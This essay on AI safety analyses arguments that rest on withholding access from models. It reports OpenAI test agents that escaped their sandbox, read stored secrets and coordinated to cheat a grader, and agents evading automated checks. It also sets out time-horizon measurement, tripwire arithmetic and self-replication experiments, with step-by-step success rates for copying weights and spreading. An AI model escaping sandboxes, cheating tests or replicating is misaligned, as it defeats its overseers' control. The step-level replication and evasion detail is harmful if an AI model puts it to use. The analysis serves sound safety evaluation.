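Developers who rely on withheld access can say that OpenAI never really withheld these affordances, because it gave its agents a leaky environment. This is largely right about contact between agents. The shared login let agents leave messages for one another, and the package service was not designed to keep its users apart. The objection is weaker for internet access. OpenAI had blocked direct access, and in early July it looked for the agents' routes and closed the ones it found. The agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. If an affordance counts as withheld only when the environment has no undiscovered flaws, inspection can never fully confirm premise 2.

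Better environments do help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors, run over transcripts of the company's recent internal tests, found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various mistakes in how staff set up the sandboxes, but had not compromised anything outside them. So what happened in July makes a sandbox much weaker evidence of safety until someone has tried hard to break out of it, preferably with the model in question. The July events do not prove that capable agents will escape from any sandbox.

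A second defence is that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for testing. WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Cools adds that the AI followed its instructions. That goes too far, since the instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, also told WVPE that the hack was the most autonomous yet seen from a language model. But the safeguards seem to matter. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' products use. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the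 break-in.

Even if those figures are right, they support a safety argument based on trustworthiness and control rather than inability. Instructions make a model less willing to break out, and monitoring helps people catch it sooner, but neither makes it unable to break out. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough when agents share what they find. Applied roughly to 700 attackers, it leaves seven, and one agent found the Hugging Face logins. The true number might have been zero, since many agents joined because others already had. Developers also have to test models with safeguards off to learn what they can do, so this setting will recur.

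Models' willingness to obtain what they are denied depends heavily on training. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model did not go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic first described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were ready to do harm to complete a narrow task.

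Defenders also stress that the July agents wanted to cheat on a test and had no plan for lasting power. The evidence supports them. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour wanted information about the grader or direct access to it. But it also tagged 66 as more broadly interested in gaining infrastructure or credentials for the group, although Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely. Agents can evidently pursue a small goal and still collect access that may be useful later. And an argument that models are unable to do something is supposed to hold whatever they want.

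Motive matters more for judging how long such activity could last. The agents mostly tried to deceive automated checks and seldom thought about hiding from people. They still went unnoticed for 11 days after the repair, which is a bad sign for detection. But they never faced a determined search, so the July events don't overturn METR's earlier judgement that a sizeable rogue deployment could not survive one.

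OpenAI did stop the activity, and it reports no effect on customer data or its products. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but responders did not begin shutting down the test runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the test from running, and it later removed the package service from its research sandboxes.

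The earlier repair is more troubling because it also did what it was meant to do. It destroyed the message board and closed the known routes, but within three days new agents had regained internet access and built another board, without needing anything from the first. One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A company that checks only for surviving agents after a clean-up could find none and still face the same problem in its next large test.

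## Task length: how long a job models can complete

Getting around a restriction usually takes many steps, because the agent has to explore, try things, drop what fails and keep track of what it has learned. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether models can complete long tasks. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced it in March 2025. A longer horizon gives some reason to doubt premise 3 of the argument from withheld access, that a model cannot get around a missing affordance before someone notices.

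### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite has had 228 tasks since January 2026.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.
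3. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this set-up on a separate group of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers look for successes that came from cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

The curve is a logistic regression. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, then

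log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At *p* = 80% the left side is about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

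Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the horizons at different success rates are not independent measurements. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Its extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many workers could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

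The people that METR times are also new to the job. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a 2026 paper by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas independent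 runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent.

### How fast the horizon is growing

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
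|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (the original ChatGPT model) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In March 2025, METR put the doubling time, the time in which the best model's horizon doubles, at about seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, re-estimated 14 models and published a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. It is tempting to conclude that progress had sped up by more than half in less than a year. But the two figures cover different periods, and METR also published estimates that separate the effect of the period from the effect of the new tasks:

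| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either suite, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, which is consistent with acceleration. But the difference between 165 and 131 days comes from the change in tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by a month. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

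The data also don't show how the curve will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth models to METR's results. The models matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Forecasters who know the data well have also had trouble predicting progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative.

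In November 2026, METR updated the plot in the paper by Kinniment and colleagues on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

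Progress inside the companies may be faster than it appears from public models. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If that carried over to time horizons, a doubling time of 4.3 months would shrink to a little over two months. It is harder for outsiders to judge how much of the speed-up AI itself caused, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

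Growth is slower in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the horizon for models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning doubles every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. On the central estimates, the ordinary horizon grows about sevenfold in a year and the horizon without written reasoning about twofold. This matters for premise 3 because a monitor can read written reasoning. If the estimates hold, most of the growth is in tasks that models can complete only by writing out their reasoning.

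### Where the test suite runs out

To place a model on its scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few hard tasks left to show where its ability ended. METR's 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the noise made it impossible to tell how much of the increase was real.

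In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Errors in those estimates most affect the horizons of the best models, because short tasks provide little information about those models' limits.

Choices in the analysis also start to matter more. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. It had not yet published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. So for about half a year before the November update, the main public series could not reliably measure further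 progress among the most capable models.

On MirrorCode, agents recreated programs that would take people weeks, which is well above the ceiling. But an agent working on MirrorCode can keep comparing its version with the original, and few long jobs offer such a reliable check. Models that can complete weeks of work on this kind of task may still manage only hours of work on others.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced log₂(*t*) in METR's formula with a flexible function *f*(log₂ *t*), which they estimated from the results of all 26 models. The new curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than the old ones did. Between 2 and 30 minutes, *f* was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore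 much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They warn, however, that nobody knows whether *f* stays straight for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data they used. If it flattens there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little change in underlying ability, whereas if it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

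They also found that the ability score α, put on a suitable scale, tracks METR's published horizons almost perfectly. An evaluator could therefore avoid part of the problem by reporting α without claiming that it corresponds to a number of hours. But a tripwire stated in units of α would mean little to anyone outside the field.

### Benchmarks and real work

OpenAI has published something that benchmarks can't provide, success rates on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. An AI classifier reads the records of past sessions and judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports the share that agents completed on their own:

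| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon for real work. If a typical task in each group is at the geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second, we can draw METR's curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve got flatter because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Two points are little evidence for a curve, and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover, but the contrast between the two horizons helps explain why people looking at the same data disagree about how fast AI is improving.

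In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do and how quickly they are improving. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

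Some of the gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as ten hours for METR could count as one hour inside OpenAI, which could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's point about slow growth is sound for 80% reliability, which matters to someone deciding whether to hand over work without checking it, but it is much less reassuring about safety. The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm requires the model to fail nearly always, and in October agents succeeded at more than a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

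Some of the rise in OpenAI's numbers may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. Success varies widely with the kind of work, so the average would rise if researchers delegated more monitoring and less coding, even with no change in the models. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them and 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

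An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent trying to escape from a sandbox can't openly ask its user for help when it gets stuck.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing of substance, because its tasks are too unlike real work and its human completion times come from too small and biased a sample. Much of the first objection comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require an agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes.

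METR accepts that these differences affect the level of the horizon. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. It defends the trend by pointing to benchmarks in other domains, where it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that agreement among those benchmarks proves little because they share the same faults: many use guesses of how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them.

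OpenAI's internal results are a better reply than more benchmarks would be. Nobody designed those tasks to be easy to score, and the implied 50% horizon still doubled in about five months, close to METR's 4.3. The horizon was far shorter than on METR's suite, as Witkin would expect. But OpenAI's classifier could judge only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so some bias towards checkable work remains.

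In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Some OpenAI researchers similarly complain that agents lack "research taste".

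These results are more relevant to whether agents could keep tools or access than to whether they could gain them, because staying hidden takes much the same judgement as designing a good evaluation. An agent looking for a connection can tell clearly whether it has found one that works, and models have improved fastest on tasks with this kind of feedback.

### How early a tripwire has to be

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous in a certain setting when its time horizon reaches *H*. A tripwire at *H* would come too late, because time passes between the measurement and an effective response, and models improve in the meantime. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and the delay is *T* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during the delay. The tripwire therefore has to be no higher than

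*H* / 2^(*T*/*D*)

The table shows this calculation for several doubling times. Three are METR's estimates for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024. Another, 3.6 months, is the midpoint of the last two. The 40-hour danger level is only an illustration.

| Doubling time | Factor for a 3-month delay | Factor for a 9-month delay | Tripwire if the danger level is 40 hours and the delay 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
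| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.4 | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | 1.6 | 4.3 | 9.4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 hours |
| 2.9 months | 2.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 hours |

A nine-month delay is plausible, since METR's latest verdict on rogue deployments was already that old by December 2026. METR's horizon tests take at least one or two weeks to run, and METR warns that publication can come much later. Public measurements also lag behind the models that companies use internally. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's work at Anthropic gave it access to results for three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. Once a developer has the results, it needs time to respond, and better security can take months to build.

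Shortening the delay helps more than refining the estimate of the doubling time, *D*. During a nine-month delay, the length of task models can complete grows by a factor of 8.6 if *D* is 2.9 months, or 2.4 if *D* is 7 months. With a three-month delay, the factor is at most about 2, so the uncertainty matters little. A developer can shorten the delay by testing its own models during training and preparing its response in advance.

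The tripwire also needs a margin for measurement error. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. To allow for an error of that size and a nine-month delay, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer would have to divide the danger level by about 31. For a danger level of 40 hours, that puts the tripwire at 77 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which METR first measured in April 2025, is above that, with a horizon of about two hours. A developer with a noisy test and a slow response would therefore have had to act in the spring of 2025 on a danger that might have been a year or more away. This calculation is cautious, and a better test suite would need a smaller allowance for error.

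The calculation also assumes that growth is steady and that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so a margin of 5.7 in that range would have given very little time. If difficulty is also flat across some range of tasks that take days or weeks, a model could go from the tripwire to the danger level in a single release.

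### From task length to withheld access

METR's tests give agents the tools they need, so a high score doesn't show that a model would obtain tools withheld from it. Task length is most relevant to limits on memory between sessions, because a model that can finish long jobs in one session needs that memory less.

Someone has to find out how long it would take a person to get internet access, credentials or computing power from inside the sandbox. A developer could time security engineers attempting it in a closed copy of the sandbox, starting with only what the agent has. That time could then be compared with the model's time horizon. It would be an upper limit for the easiest route, since the engineers might miss a shorter one.

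The developer then has to choose a success rate, and 50% is much too high for an inability argument. If thousands of agents run in the sandbox, a 10% chance of success for each is already alarming. With β at 0.6, the 10% horizon is about 13 times as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of a little over three hours would therefore have a 10% chance of completing a route that takes engineers 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about that long in August 2025.

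That example almost certainly exaggerates the danger in some respects. METR's curve is least reliable at its ends, and mistakes seldom have consequences in the tasks behind it, whereas a failed attempt on a real sandbox may alert someone. Agents that fail a task also tend to fail it repeatedly, so thousands of runs don't amount to thousands of independent chances. These are reasons to test the model in question on the route itself, but they don't make a long horizon evidence that the model can't succeed.

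The developer's claim would still have support if the upper limit of the model's horizon, at a low success rate and after allowing for the delay, were shorter than the shortest route anyone has found out of the sandbox. That may be possible for a weak model and a well-built sandbox. METR's earlier suite could not show this for the best models of 2026, because it had too few tasks they couldn't do to set an upper limit. The claim should end if the model completes a task of the same length and kind as the known route without help, even occasionally. A company whose sandbox has already failed can start with that failure, by having engineers repeat the breakout in a closed copy and recording the hours it takes.

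## Replication tests: which steps models can already do

A model replicates itself when it sets up a working copy on a machine that nobody provided for the purpose. The copy would have its own computing power and probably its own internet connection, so withholding several kinds of tools and access would no longer limit the model.

### Why evaluators test the steps separately

In a full replication test on the open internet, an agent would take over or rent real machines and leave working copies of itself on them, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy afterwards. Such a test also gives little information while models are failing it, because two models may both score zero even if one fails at the first step and the other at the last. Testing each step separately shows which one stops a model. One such step is enough to argue that the model can't replicate, provided there is no way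 around it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark on this reasoning in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* describes how the institute adapted fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from an accident and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. AISI arrived at four abilities:

| Domain | What the model must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
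| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto computing power | Set itself up on new machines | Create copies that can create further copies |
| Persistence | Keep access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Run a system that coordinates many machines |

The four domains contain 20 task families and 86 tasks. AISI ran the tasks in a sandbox, where possible with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The best of the seven models it tested had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. Developers have released several generations of models since, so these scores are out of date.

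AISI claimed that a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate, but not that a model that can do them all would manage to replicate from start to finish. The first claim depends on the fault tree being complete, because a model that fails a task might still replicate by a route that doesn't include it.

### From single attempts to a whole chain

Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

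pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

and a pass@10 of 50% means that *p* is only 6.7%. At the other extreme, a model might always succeed at half the tasks in a family and never at the rest. Its pass@10 would also be 50%, but so would its success rate per attempt. A pass@10 of 50% is therefore compatible with any rate from 6.7% to 50%. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a model on one task usually end the same way, so the true rate may often be well above the minimum.

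The difference is much larger when an agent has to complete several steps in a row. Suppose replication takes four independent steps, each with a pass@10 of 50%. An agent with ten attempts at every step completes the chain 6% of the time. With one attempt at each step and the minimum success rate of 6.7% per attempt, it completes the chain about once in 50,000 tries. At a rate of 90%, it would do so 66% of the time.

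According to AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench families, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten attempts at each task, so they are not directly comparable with the pass@10 scores.

AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. The tasks were also simplified versions of the real ones. Success also becomes less likely as steps are added. If a model has a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it has only a 13% chance of completing all four.

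Models were similarly weak at sequences of steps in AISI's hacking exercises. In 2025, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage attack on a simulated network, but seldom the other two. But by about May 2026, AISI had seen two models, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.5, complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

### Palisade's end-to-end test

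Palisade Research has tested most of the replication chain in a single experiment. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put an agent on a machine that held a model's weights. They told the agent to break into a second machine, copy the weights there and get the copy running. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request.

The table shows how many runs completed each step, out of those that had completed the previous step. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

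| Step | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take full control of the target | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Find the model's files | 35 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 35 | 34 of 34 |
| Copy the weights | 8 of 35 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 35 | 29 of 34 |
| Start the software that runs the model | 4 of 8 | 26 of 32 | 34 of 35 | 12 of 29 |
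| Get an answer from the copy | 2 of 4 | 6 of 26 | 29 of 34 | 12 of 12 |
| *Average of the five steps* | 64% | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| *Whole chain* | 6% | 16% | 81% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% is too large to be due to chance. With 36 runs for each model, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%.

The targets, however, were very weak. Palisade built each one with a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system. Breaking in also revealed the login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely expose in this way. Palisade gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that finding a machine like this on the internet that is both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside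 the laboratory.

Palisade had the Claude and GPT models copy another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because their own weights are on their developers' servers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is open-weight, which means anyone can download it. Smaller Qwen models, however, copied their own weights. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, needs only a single data-centre chip and succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4.

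Excluding refusals raises some of the scores considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate would be 15% if refusals counted as failures. Excluding them is right for an inability argument, which concerns what a model could do if it tried. Qwen's refusals were also inconsistent, and Palisade could get around them by describing the task differently.

Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to the next. From a single prompt, it copied itself in turn to three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. One demonstration shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often it would work. If each copy succeeded 33% of the time, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

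### The weakest step

Every Claude model in Palisade's test took control of the target almost every time, so the improvement between models came from later steps. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and started the software, but most of its copies never responded. Opus 4.6 reliably copied the weights and got the copies to respond.

Opus 4.5 was weakest at the last step, with a 23% success rate, so it would have completed only 23% of runs even with every other step perfect. Raising that step alone to Opus 4.6's 85% would have raised its overall success rate from 16% to 60%. An evaluator tracking the average across steps would have seen a moderate rise between the two models, from 78% to 96%, while the chance of completing the whole job rose fivefold.

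These calculations don't assume that the steps are independent, because each figure counts only runs that got that far. Evaluators who test steps separately can't avoid the assumption as easily. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing all four could be anywhere from 60%, if the failures fall in different runs, to 90%, if they all fall in the same ones. For steps at 50%, the range is 0% to 50%. Separate scores therefore set an upper limit on success in a single pass, but are a much weaker guide to how often an agent would actually succeed.

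### Retries, shared failures and detection

Retries help most when an agent can keep its progress. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps, three attempts at the whole sequence give it an 18% chance of finishing. Being able to try each step up to three times before moving on raises that chance to 59%.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied retries on a larger scale. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. The researchers released it in 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, all with planted flaws. It gained administrator access in 44% of attempts and copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. It still spread to an average of 62% of the network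 in seven days, because its copies could keep retrying machines that had resisted them.

Failures on the same machine had shared causes, so repeated attempts helped less than independent ones would have. Some machines were quick to break into while others withstood many attempts, and some could be entered only with a password found elsewhere on the network. If attempts had been independent, each with a 39% chance of success, at least one of five would have succeeded 92% of the time.

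The 88% also depended heavily on the researchers' help. The model kept making errors when it tried to install its own copy, so Guan and colleagues built tools that handled much of the installation. In most of the experiments, the copies also relied on a shared pool of chips to run the model. In a separate test, the worm installed and started the model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

Retries can also succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent, because agents can learn from earlier failures. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested at Anthropic whether models could spread across cheap connected devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The success rate for setting up a model on a device rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each generation of copies left debugging notes for the next, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*.

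Detection works against retries. Suppose an agent can try a step as often as it likes, but each failure has a probability *d* of getting it caught and shut down. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent eventually completes the step with probability

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

For a chain of four such steps, this gives:

| Chance that a failure gets the agent caught | Whole chain, steps at 50% | Whole chain, steps at 90% |
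|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 96% |
| 50% | 20% | 81% |
| 100% | 6% | 66% |

Good monitoring is a strong defence against an agent that often fails, but it becomes much weaker when failures are rare. The formula leaves out the chance that a successful step exposes the agent, which matters more as agents improve. Air and colleagues note that replication leaves visible signs, such as very large file transfers, although these are also routine in companies that work with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

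AISI's own case falls between those two times. In July 2026, agents it was testing took unsanctioned actions online. AISI's *Incident Report* found such actions directed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that the activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July. AISI contained it within about an hour of noticing it.

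### Which steps stayed hard

In April 2025, AISI found three main obstacles. Models couldn't pass identity checks, had trouble getting weights past more realistic defences, and struggled to set up robust, lasting copies from scratch. By the third quarter of 2025, models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but still weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to machines.

Models are now much better at setting up a copy. This accounts for nearly all the improvement in Palisade's test, and Zhou and Freeman found progress even among small models. One with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps in replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, completed the whole sequence. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic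 alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices on a test network in four of five runs. The devices required no login, so Anthropic treats the result as an upper limit on real-world success.

It is less clear whether models can now pass identity checks. All seven models failed RepliBench's simple version of the "know your customer" checks that banks use, although AISI expected rapid improvement because better image generators had since come out. The replication experiments by Palisade, by Guan and colleagues and by Anthropic didn't test this, because their agents took over machines and never had to rent one. Moon reports that an agent in AISI's July tests invented online identities, but making up a profile is much easier than satisfying a bank. Identity checks may well still stop models, but they protect less than they seemed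 to in 2025, because an agent that can take over a badly secured machine needs neither a bank account nor a cloud provider's approval.

The protection around a model's own weights has been tested less. Palisade's agents started on a machine that already held the weights they had to copy. GLM-5.2 was spreading an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far easier to move than a leading model. Open-weight models don't face this barrier, because anyone can download the files, but it may be the most important one left for the strongest closed models. Tests that provide the weights don't measure whether a model could get past it.

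Models' ability to persist after copying themselves is also largely unproven. *SOCK* (2025), a paper on another replication benchmark, notes that earlier experiments often left persistence out of their criteria. Palisade counted a run as successful as soon as the copy answered, and ended its chain after three copies. The worm kept going for seven days, but its designers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so we can't infer from this how long it would last against people looking for it. The closest thing to a test is still METR's judgement from early 2026 that a sizeable rogue deployment could not survive an active investigation.

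Evidence from ordinary malicious software suggests that persistence needn't require much skill where owners neglect their devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that one such program, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by an earlier program, Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified. The remaining 8% could be enough for a program that copies itself to start again.

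Models that can replicate are still too large for such devices, and small models that fit on them make too many mistakes. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run a model of 26 billion parameters, which then produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, an agent would need a month to write a million tokens. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

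### What should count as a tripwire

The claim that a model can't replicate should end when the model does the whole job under realistic defences. A suitable test would meet four conditions:

1. The agent starts with only the affordances it has in use, and nobody gives it a target or login details.
2. The weights it has to copy are behind the same protections as the developer's real ones.
3. The machines it can reach have up-to-date software, working monitoring and people who respond to alerts.
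4. The copy has to keep running for a period fixed in advance and make a working copy of its own.

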